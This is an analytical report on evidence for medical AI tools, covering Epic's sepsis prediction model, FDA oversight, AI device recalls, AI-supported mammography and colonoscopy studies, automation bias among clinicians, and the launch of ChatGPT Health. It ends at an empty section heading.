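In 2021 Singh and his colleagues published what they described as the first independent validation of the model. They compared its scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a stay as involving sepsis if it met federal surveillance criteria, or if it had a diagnosis code for sepsis plus two signs of inflammation and one of organ failure within six hours. By that definition, 2,552 stays, or 7 percent, involved sepsis.

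The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

Michigan's hospital used an alert threshold of 6, which was within the range Epic recommended. At that threshold the model had a sensitivity of 33 percent, meaning that it flagged a third of the patients with sepsis. Its specificity was 83 percent, meaning that it correctly stayed silent for 83 percent of the patients without sepsis. For 1,000 patients like Michigan's, this works out as follows:

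- **With sepsis:** 70 patients. The model flags 23 of them and misses 47.
- **Without sepsis:** 930 patients. The model flags 17 percent of them, which is 158 false alerts.

Only 23 of the 181 alerts are correct, or about one in eight. Patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by 13 to one, so false alerts far outnumber true ones even with a specificity of 83 percent. In a hospital where only 3 percent of patients had sepsis, the same model would raise about 10 true alerts and 165 false ones.

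The example also shows why overall accuracy is a poor measure here. The model correctly classifies 795 of the 1,000 patients, but a model that never raised an alert would correctly classify 930 while missing every case of sepsis.

Staff who responded to every alert would have had even more work, because a patient's score can cross the threshold repeatedly. They would have had to make 109 evaluations to find one patient who would develop sepsis within four hours.

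### Why Epic's own figures were higher

Epic counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and hospitals bill in different ways. It also dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Epic therefore credited the model with cases that doctors had already recognised, although a warning is most useful for the cases they miss. Even so, Singh did not accuse Epic of getting its analysis wrong.

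The first version also used antibiotic orders as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics, the score jumps at 12:15, and the patient meets the formal criteria at three o'clock. The model would be credited with almost three hours' warning, even though its score rose because of the doctor's order. Kamran and colleagues tested for this in 2024 by discarding every prediction made after treatment had begun. The model's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, as Dutta and colleagues recount.

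The first version also did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Other outside tests also found poor performance, including *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024), which covered two county emergency departments. A 2023 study by Cull and colleagues was an exception. It identified sepsis by diagnosis codes, much as Epic had done, and found an AUC of 0.83.

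### Epic's reply

Epic objected that Michigan's threshold was too low for ordinary use. In *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, the company told Fierce Healthcare that the threshold would suit a rapid response team that wanted to check many patients, but that doctors and nurses would want a higher one with fewer false alerts. Epic also said that the researchers had ignored the tuning hospitals must do before using the model, and that customers could see the full formula. The company argued in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

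The threshold argument is only partly right. A higher threshold would reduce false alerts, but the model would miss more patients with sepsis, and it already misses 47 of the 70. The choice of threshold also cannot explain the AUC of 0.63, because the AUC summarises performance at every threshold.

The 183 patients are a better argument for the model because they had sepsis and did not get antibiotics in time, so an alert might have helped them. But the model flagged 6,971 stays, about 38 for each of these patients. It raised no alert for roughly 680 others whose antibiotics were late, so it found only about one in five of the people who most needed a warning.

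Epic also cited a study at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated the system with a 4 percent reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. Cull and colleagues later reported 44 percent lower odds of death after a hospital introduced alerts based on the model. Before-and-after studies like theirs have a particular weakness with sepsis, because a campaign against the condition makes staff look harder for it. They then record more mild cases, and the death rate among recorded cases falls even if treatment does not improve.

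In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 health care organisations still used the first version of the model, according to Epic figures reported in Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Some may have tested it on their own patients and found a threshold that worked. Others probably had not, since hospitals commonly adopt such tools without local testing. A hospital that knew of the Michigan result and kept using the model without ever testing it on its own patients would be showing something close to blind trust.

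### The revised model

In November 2022, Epic released a second version of the model, which uses a large set of decision trees instead of one fixed formula. Epic trained it on Sepsis-3, a clinical definition of sepsis that combines suspected infection with worsening organ function. Each health system can retrain the model on its own patients' data. Ninety-five organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025.

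Wong and colleagues, including Singh, tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. They found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The old version achieved 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients.

False alerts remained common. The table shows the earlier calculation for the new version alongside the 2021 result. The researchers set each system's threshold so that the new model would flag 60 percent of the sepsis cases.

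| Health system and version | Sepsis cases per 1,000 patients | Flagged | Missed | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, first version | 70 | 23 | 47 | 158 |
| Michigan, second version | 41 | 25 | 16 | 163 |
| Oregon, second version | 64 | 38 | 26 | 112 |
| Emory (Atlanta), second version | 35 | 21 | 14 | 58 |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland), second version | 18 | 11 | 7 | 39 |

The two Michigan rows use different definitions of sepsis, so they are only roughly comparable. The differences between the four systems matter more to a hospital considering the model. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to flag 60 percent of cases, while Emory needed 37, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more patients than it expected.

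The table also leaves out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores at that stage. At Michigan these patients made up 30 percent of sepsis cases, so the model flagged about 42 percent of all cases, rather than 60 percent. No model could have given much warning for these patients, but a hospital might not realise that the 60 percent figure excludes them.

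The number of sepsis cases depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues ran the new version at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham without showing its scores to staff. Among 198,494 encounters, they counted 5,832 cases under Sepsis-3 but 2,366 under the definition the government uses for hospital quality reports. The AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three definitions. It was also higher in the emergency department than in intensive care, where nearly everyone is very ill. At every threshold, at most half of the flagged patients had sepsis.

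Sepsis models can score one patient hundreds of times, but most researchers evaluate them using only the highest score before sepsis begins, or the highest of the whole stay if it never does. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, argue that this makes a model look better than it is, because it discards many of the false alerts that staff receive. In 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals, the usual method gave an AUC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for each true one. When the team judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62 and the false alerts rose to 24 for each true one.

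The AUC of 0.62 is probably too pessimistic for a hospital that retrains the model, since Tuttle and colleagues tested the version that Epic ships. Studies of retrained versions found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for individual predictions. More worryingly, the AUC fell to 0.53 when Tuttle and colleagues simulated silencing repeat alerts for eight hours. Hospitals often silence repeat alerts for some hours to spare their staff, but an early false alert can then block a true one that would have followed.

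None of these three studies measured whether patients did better because of the alerts, which is a question for randomised trials.

### What US rules required

In 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which took some decision-support software out of the reach of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that regulates medical devices. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the four conditions that such software has to meet:

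1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace from a heart monitor.
2. It works from medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or offers recommendations.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

A sepsis score could seem to meet all four, and the Michigan team blamed "loose federal regulations" and easy installation for the model's spread. In September 2022 the FDA took a stricter view, declaring that software giving a risk score for a specific disease was a device. Discoveries in Health Policy's *FDA Releases Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) quotes a headline in which the news site STAT said that AI tools to warn of sepsis should be regulated as devices. Epic declined to comment, according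 to MedTech Dive. FDA guidance is not legally binding, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the second version of Epic's model after the agency issued this guidance.

The FDA relaxed its position in January 2026. According to *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026), the agency deleted the statement about risk scores and said it would not enforce device rules on some software that gives a single recommendation. One example is a program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA would still regulate the same program if it predicted trouble within the next 24 hours.

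A sepsis alert concerns the next few hours, so by that reasoning it remains a device. The CITI Program, which runs training courses in research rules, also lists time-critical sepsis alerts among the software that the FDA still regulates. The distinction makes sense because a doctor with minutes to decide has little time to question a score. But Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the FDA has not explained how far ahead software must predict to be exempt from review.

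The agency also eased its demands for disclosure. In both versions of the guidance, it asks developers to describe a program's inputs and algorithm in plain language, but in the 2026 version it accepts a summary of the general approach, with the most important information first. A shorter description may well suit a busy nurse better, but only test results can show how many of the program's alerts are false on her ward. A separate federal rule on certified records software, finalised in December 2023, addressed testing more directly. It called for vendors to give hospitals details of how a predictive tool was built and tested, including any external validation, but did not require external validation.

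### Recalls of approved AI devices

FDA authorisation would not have guaranteed a test on patients either. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows "substantial equivalence" to an existing product. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* warns that this can pass gaps in evidence from one device to the next, since the older product may have had little testing itself. Boeing benefited from a similar allowance when it certified the 737 MAX as an update.

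Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 authorised AI devices to the FDA's recall records. Sixty of the devices had been involved in 182 recalls, and 43 percent of those recalls came within a year of clearance. That figure is a share of recalls, not a failure rate for devices, nearly 97 percent of which had no recall in their first year. An early recall can also be a good sign if it means someone noticed a fault quickly.

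Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar gap among 903 devices. Makers or regulators had recalled 7.8 percent of those without a clinical study and 2.6 percent of those with one. The gap narrowed when the team adjusted for other differences. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, the estimated risk of recall within a year was 4.9 percent without a study and 3.7 percent with one, but both estimates were very uncertain. Untested devices probably fail more often, but we can't tell from these data how much of the difference is due to the missing tests.

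Recalls are also a poor way to discover that a product does not help. Someone is likely to report a surgical tool that breaks, but if a sepsis model gives no alert for a patient who was already very ill and she dies, her death looks like the result of her illness.

### The TruDi navigation system

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021 its seller, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the device, which had been on the market for about three years. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, published in February 2026, found that the FDA had received eight reports of malfunctions or injuries before the change and at least 100 afterwards.

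The later reports, which run to November 2025, describe injuries to at least 10 people. In most of these cases, the system allegedly misled surgeons about the position of their instruments. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued. One lawsuit alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80 percent accuracy in some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the claims in the lawsuits.

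Acclarent denies the allegations and says it distributed the system but did not design or make it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the AI to any injury.

Integra is right about the limits of the reports. The FDA warns that they can be incomplete or duplicated and cannot establish a cause. The yearly number of reports rose about ninefold, but surgeons may also have used the system more often, and news of a lawsuit can prompt people to report. Nobody can calculate a rate without the number of operations in each period, and NHTSA has the same difficulty with Tesla's crashes. Still, a ninefold rise in reports about a device that guides instruments near the brain is a good reason to find out how many operations there were.

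Other makers gave more specific answers. Medtronic reviewed 16 reports that its AI-assisted heart monitors had overlooked abnormal rhythms, and concluded that the device had missed only one. Samsung Medison said that a report of its ultrasound software mislabelling parts of a fetus did not indicate a safety issue. Both companies were assessing their own products, though their conclusions may be correct. The FDA has also lost some of its ability to check such conclusions, because about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one of its main review units were laid off or resigned in early 2025. The health department says that the agency applies the same rigorous standards as before and is recruiting.

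### Running the model silently first

Mass General Brigham rightly tested the sepsis model before considering whether to use it. It retrained the software on its own patients, ran it for more than five months without showing anyone the scores, and compared the results with several definitions of sepsis. A silent run like this cannot harm patients, and it keeps alerts from changing the treatment that researchers later use to decide who had sepsis. Silent runs are much harder to arrange once staff depend on a tool. The four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied could not run both versions silently because they needed the alerts for patient care.

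Small hospitals would struggle to do this alone. To measure a sensitivity of about 60 percent to within five percentage points, a hospital needs roughly 370 cases of sepsis. If 3 percent of its patients develop sepsis, it would have to follow more than 12,000 patients. Several similar hospitals could pool their results, or a regional centre could run the test for them, as long as each hospital also checked the alert threshold locally.

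The test should count only warnings that arrive before staff begin to investigate or treat the patient for sepsis. It should report false alerts as staff would receive them, with any muting switched on. If the results are good enough, the hospital could introduce the alerts on some wards first and measure whether patients there get antibiotics sooner, and whether more people without sepsis get them needlessly.

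A surgical device like TruDi allows a more direct check, because an instrument's true position can be measured. The maker could place instruments at known points in model heads and compare those points with the positions shown on the screen, with the AI on and off. That would show whether the new software had made the system less accurate before a surgeon relied on it next to an artery.

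## AI in cancer screening: a large trial and a loss of skill

Hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis model before anyone had independently tested it. Researchers in Sweden were more careful with an AI that helps radiologists read mammograms, the X-ray images used in breast screening. They used it in screening about 53,000 women, gave a similar number the usual screening, and counted the cancers each approach missed.

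Breast screening had already had a disappointing experience with software. An earlier generation of tools, called computer-aided detection, won approval in the United States and spread widely. Years later, studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to show the expected benefit, as the breast radiologist Pesapane recounts in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*

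A trial like the Swedish one tests how well people work with a tool, so it can't show how well they would work if they lost it. A smaller study of bowel examinations in Poland suggests that doctors who get used to AI may find less without it than they did before they started using it.

### The Swedish trial

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) compared this standard with AI-supported reading in women who joined the trial between April 2021 and December 2022 and were randomly assigned to one or the other.

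The AI gave every scan a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90 percent of scans went to a single reader. Every 100 scans would therefore need about 110 readings, instead of 200 if two radiologists read each one. That is a cut of 45 percent, close to the measured cut of 44 percent.

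The table scales the results to 100,000 women. The number of cancers found at screening comes from an earlier report on the same trial, which *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* summarises.

| Per 100,000 women | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 640 | 500 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 155 | 176 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
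| False alarms | about 1,500 | about 1,500 |

Radiologists therefore found more cancers in the AI group, with far less work and no increase in false alarms. This is much better evidence than hospitals had for the sepsis model, or than most AI devices have when they reach the market.

Detecting harmless cancers may account for part of the rise from 73.8 to 80.5 percent in the share of cancers found at screening. Screening with AI found 140 more cancers per 100,000 women, but only 21 fewer appeared between screenings. Random assignment made the two groups alike, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The share found at screening rose for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to where they began, which are more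 often harmless. This is evidence against harmless cancers being the main explanation for the rise. The trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis, as Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

### How a non-inferiority trial works

The trial mainly checked that AI-supported screening did not miss more cancers than the usual method. It was a non-inferiority trial, in which researchers decide in advance how much worse a new method could be and still be acceptable. This design makes sense when the new method has another advantage, in this case a large saving in radiologists' time.

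Gommers and colleagues set the limit at a 20 percent increase in cancers appearing between screenings. With the usual screening, 176 such cancers appeared per 100,000 women, so the limit allowed up to 35 more with AI. The rate with AI was 12 percent lower, but allowing for chance, the true effect could be anything from 35 percent fewer cancers to 18 percent more. Because 18 is below 20, the AI narrowly passed.

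ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* states that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12 percent, but that benefit is not established, because the same range shows that the trial is also compatible with no reduction. The AI group also had fewer large and aggressive cancers between screenings (38 large ones against 48, for example), but differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

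The right limit depends on a judgement about how many later cancers are worth accepting for a 44 percent cut in reading. A country with plenty of radiologists might reasonably choose a limit stricter than 20 percent.

### Other software, countries and versions

The trial tested one product, Transpara, in one national programme, where two radiologists already read each scan. Studies elsewhere have mostly found similar results. Germany's *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covered about 463,000 women and found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, but was not randomised. In Korea, where one radiologist reads each scan, detection rose from 5.0 to 5.7 per 1,000 with AI. Another study replaced one of two radiologists with AI and found about as many cancers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*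 calculated an average across the Swedish trial and the last two studies, but advised against using it because the studies were designed to answer different questions.

Even a hospital that buys Transpara may not get version 1.7, which the Swedish trial tested. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on past scans. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 percent, so more of those cancers would go to two readers under the Swedish rules. Both versions gave the top score to about 45 percent of the cancers that had appeared between screenings.

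This is encouraging, but past scans can't show how radiologists respond to a new version's scores and marks. Requiring a small test of this with radiologists before a major update would be reasonable.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes any she finds. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates tend to develop fewer cancers later.

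AI can mark possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. Across 20 randomised trials, it raised the detection rate by about eight percentage points. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy warned in 2019 that doctors might lose skill by relying on it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no earlier research that had tested this for colonoscopy.

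Four Polish centres began using AI in late 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on for some days and off for others. This let Budzyń and colleagues compare how the same 19 doctors performed without AI before and after its introduction. They studied about three months before and three months after, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change. All the doctors were experienced, with an average of nearly 28 years in practice.

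Before AI was introduced, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent). After its introduction, they found an adenoma in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without it (22.4 percent). Allowing for chance, the true fall could be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex barely changed the result.

With the AI on, the same centres found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients. That was lower than the doctors' rate before they had any AI, though chance could explain the difference.

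The missed growths were probably not the most dangerous ones. The number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed the same, and the doctors found eight cancers after the change and six before.

### Other explanations for the fall

On 1 January 2022, midway through the study, Poland suspended its national programme of screening colonoscopies. The four centres used the free time to see more patients from their waiting lists, and their number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that busier doctors may have been tired or hurried. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel, so they could not check.

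The patients may also have differed in ways that age and sex do not capture. The reason for the examination was unknown for 37 percent of them. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, as often happens when a high rate is partly due to chance. The study had no centre that went through the same suspension without introducing AI, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

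Osmani also doubted that doctors with such long experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. The distinction affects the remedy, because a habit is easier to restore than a skill, but a patient whose adenoma the doctor misses faces the same risk either way.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, offered a more hopeful interpretation. They argued that when a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. This may happen, but if the doctors in Poland had used their attention better, they would probably have found more adenomas with AI than they had found alone, and they did not.

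In their reply, the Polish researchers called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for trials to determine whether the effect is real. That caution is about right, because although the fall was large and appeared at all four centres, too much else changed at the same time to attribute it to AI alone.

### Later studies of skill

The best later evidence comes from Norway. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. The study measured the share of patients in whom a doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

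| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Their rate stayed somewhat higher afterwards, but this later gain almost disappeared when the team adjusted for which doctors had done the examinations, because those with the lowest rates did few in the last phase. The experienced doctors did not improve with the AI, and their rate did not clearly fall after they stopped using it. Allowing for chance, their final rate could be as low as about 23 percent, so a modest loss is possible, but a loss as large as the one in Poland is unlikely.

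The two studies may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone, which would fit a change of habit better than a loss of skill. The Norwegian study also left out the smallest polyps, which may be the ones an inattentive doctor misses first.

A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, found that doctors' detection without AI held steady over the three years after AI was introduced. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this "a reassuring signal". But doctors also improve with practice over three years, which could hide a loss of skill from using AI.

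### When the advice is wrong

Lost skill would matter less if doctors could still recognise the AI's mistakes. Experiments on automation bias suggest that they often can't.

In the best-known of these experiments, Dratsch and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20 percent of the time and the most experienced 46 percent.

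The experiment used no real AI, mistakes could not harm patients, and an error rate of 30 percent is far higher than in practice. The experiment shows that experts can be misled, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested ten readers from the British screening service using real AI software. Each read 60 mammograms alone and again with the AI six weeks later. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had failed to mark. The readers caught a median of 71 percent of these alone, but 39 percent with the AI. They coped much better with false alarms, and wrongly flagged fewer healthy women with the AI than without it.

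An unmarked scan may therefore be more dangerous than a wrongly marked one, because a mark gives the reader something specific to examine and reject. Eye-tracking showed that readers fixed their gaze slightly less often on cases where the AI had missed a cancer, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. That difference seems too small to explain the fall, so readers may also have seen some of the cancers and dismissed them.

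This result is compatible with the Swedish trial. Suppose an AI fails to mark 15 of every 100 cancers, and readers catch 39 percent of those instead of 71 percent. They then miss about five more cancers than they would have without the AI. If the AI helps them find more than five cancers among the other 85 that they would otherwise have missed, the programme still finds more cancers overall. But the women with the five missed cancers are worse off than if the hospital had never bought the AI.

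Warning doctors about AI errors does not solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues) describes a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using and questioning AI. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. NEJM Clinician reported that about 70 percent of participants consulted the AI. Doctors offered sound advice scored 84.9 percent on average, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3 percent.

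Only half of the flawed group's cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably larger than the average. But because the trial compared bad advice with good advice and had no group without AI, some of the gap may reflect help the flawed group did not get, rather than harm from the errors. The trial also had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the training may have helped somewhat.

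*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) found that physicians kept trusting an AI's mistaken classifications even though they had the information to correct them. In one of the two experiments, they did not notice that a treatment had no effect. This comes close to blind trust. However, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found that clinicians agreed with wrong advice less often than with right advice, and that bad advice lowered their trust in the system. In one experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

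A well-designed warning may help more than general training. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested one on 72 doctors, again with errors in the AI recommendations for three of six cases. Half of the doctors saw how accurate ChatGPT generally was, along with a traffic light for each case based on ratings from three other AI models. They scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations. The traffic light also relies on AI, so it would fail if all the models made the same mistake.

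### How a choice becomes dependence

Suppose the Polish results are entirely due to AI, and a hospital has the same figures. When it buys the software, its doctors find adenomas in 28.4 percent of patients without help, so it could cancel the contract without lowering that rate. Three months later, a manager checks whether the purchase was worthwhile. She finds a rate of 25.3 percent with the AI on and 22.4 percent with it off, so she sensibly keeps it. But the hospital now finds fewer adenomas than before it bought the software, and would find even fewer if it switched the software off.

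The AI appears more useful as the doctors get worse at working without it. The manager can discover this only if someone recorded the detection rate before the doctors started using AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the same problem has made AI look better in some randomised trials, because doctors in the comparison group may already have become used to working with it.

If the effect fades as quickly as the Norwegian results suggest, the hospital's doctors could regain their skill by working without AI for a while. But every doctor in both studies had learned to do colonoscopies without AI, and someone who trains with it from the first day has no earlier skill to regain.

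A hospital can also become dependent on AI even if its doctors lose no skill. A programme needs 200,000 readings to screen 100,000 women with two readers each, but only about 112,000 with the Swedish system. If it reduces its staff to match, by letting radiologists go or not replacing those who retire, and the AI then fails, the remaining radiologists can give only about 56,000 women two readings in the same time. The others would have to wait or have their scans read by one radiologist without AI.

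The loss of skill matters even if the AI is better than the doctors, because a hospital still needs people who can work during an outage and notice when an update has made the software worse. It also needs them so that it can refuse a bad contract. Medical Economics does describe research in which adding a human check to an AI that outperformed humans made the results worse. That is a good argument against having doctors approve results they can't judge.

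### What a hospital can measure

The most important figure is how well staff perform without the tool, and a hospital should record it before switching the tool on. Afterwards, the hospital can keep some randomly chosen days or sessions free of AI and track their results separately. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend both separate records and regular practice without AI.

A hospital would need about 820 examinations before the change and 820 after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The Polish doctors each did about 42 in the three months before AI arrived. At that rate, one doctor would take almost five years to do 820. Hospitals should therefore measure whole departments, or pool their results with others, rather than judge individual doctors on a few dozen examinations.

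Working without AI on some days also means withholding it from some patients. That is easy to justify where its benefit is doubtful, as it seems to be for experienced doctors doing colonoscopies, but harder in breast screening. Radiologists can instead record their own reading before they open the AI's, which preserves their first judgement without depriving any patient of the AI. Pesapane recommends this as a protection against being swayed by the software. The recorded reading is an imperfect test of unaided skill, because people may search less carefully when they know that help is coming. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they expected AI support.

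Hospitals can also count how often doctors overrule the AI, but that rate alone doesn't show whether they are catching its mistakes. Suppose an AI misjudges 50 of 1,000 scans and a radiologist overrules it 50 times. She may have caught every mistake, or missed them all and rejected 50 correct results. Sánchez adds that a rate near zero could mean either that doctors accept everything or that the software is very good. Hospitals can learn more by recording the doctor's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, as *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends, and comparing them with what the patient turned out to have. They can then count how often doctors changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's result, and how often they changed a wrong answer to a right one.

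Drills can test how radiologists respond to AI mistakes that are too rare to study in ordinary work. A screening programme could occasionally include old mammograms with known cancers that its AI fails to mark, and count how many the radiologists catch. It would have to label these cases securely, hidden from the radiologists, so that no result reached a patient. The software also needs regular testing on local scans, especially after an update, as the radiologist Paola Clauser advises in Hall (2026), *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*.

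An outage drill is simpler. The programme switches the AI off for a day, screens the usual number of women, and counts how many scans two radiologists manage to read. If they fall far behind, the programme needs more readers on call or an agreed way to decide which women can safely wait.

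## Health advice from chatbots: mass use before independent testing

Doctors often follow an AI's wrong advice even though they are trained to question it. Someone who asks a chatbot about chest tightness late at night lacks that training and probably has nobody awake to check the answer with.

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce plausible replies to what people type. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 as a general tool, and people began asking it about their health. By January 2026 more than 40 million people a day were doing so, according to an OpenAI report described in Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026). OpenAI put the weekly number at 230 million that month and more than 300 million in July.

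Many of these questions are about diets or medical bills, but some affect whether a person gets treatment. *CARE-Bench* (2026), which introduces a test for medical chatbots, cites a poll by the health research organisation KFF in which 32 percent of American adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41 percent, or about one in eight of all adults, said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a healthcare provider.

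Users can learn little from experience about whether a chatbot's health advice is safe, because most symptoms go away without treatment. A chatbot that told everybody to stay at home would be right most of the time, and few of its users would have reason to complain.

### What OpenAI launched, and what it had tested

On 7 January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate space within ChatGPT where users could connect their medical records and apps such as Apple Health. The chatbot could then use information such as test results or sleep data in its answers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) suggested using it to understand results, prepare for appointments and compare insurance. OpenAI first gave access to a small group of users.

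OpenAI had tested its models a good deal. Over two years, more than 260 physicians had commented on the models' answers over 600,000 times. With their help, OpenAI built HealthBench, which scores replies to realistic health questions against criteria that doctors wrote, such as whether a reply recommends urgent care when it should. This is a more relevant test than a medical exam. But OpenAI designed the test and applied it to its own product, and the announcement gave no figure for how often the product missed an emergency. HealthBench also doesn't measure what people do after reading the replies.

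No regulator had to approve the product before its release. Under US law, whether something is a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it for, and OpenAI states that Health is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". A product that merely informs people doesn't need the exemption for some hospital software, which covers only tools for health professionals. According to Gizmodo, the FDA's commissioner has said that some software can give health information without being regulated by the agency.

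That distinction is hard to maintain in practice. OpenAI also said that its physicians helped shape how urgently the chatbot encourages people to see a clinician, which is much of what a triage nurse does. Someone deciding whether to drive to hospital will act on the chatbot's answer, whatever OpenAI intended.

The small initial release was sensible, but it limited less than it seemed to. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), which announced the release to all American adults that July, reported that early users had more than 70 percent of their health conversations outside the dedicated space. The waiting list controlled who could connect their records, but anyone could still ask ordinary ChatGPT about symptoms such as a tight chest.

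### The Mount Sinai test

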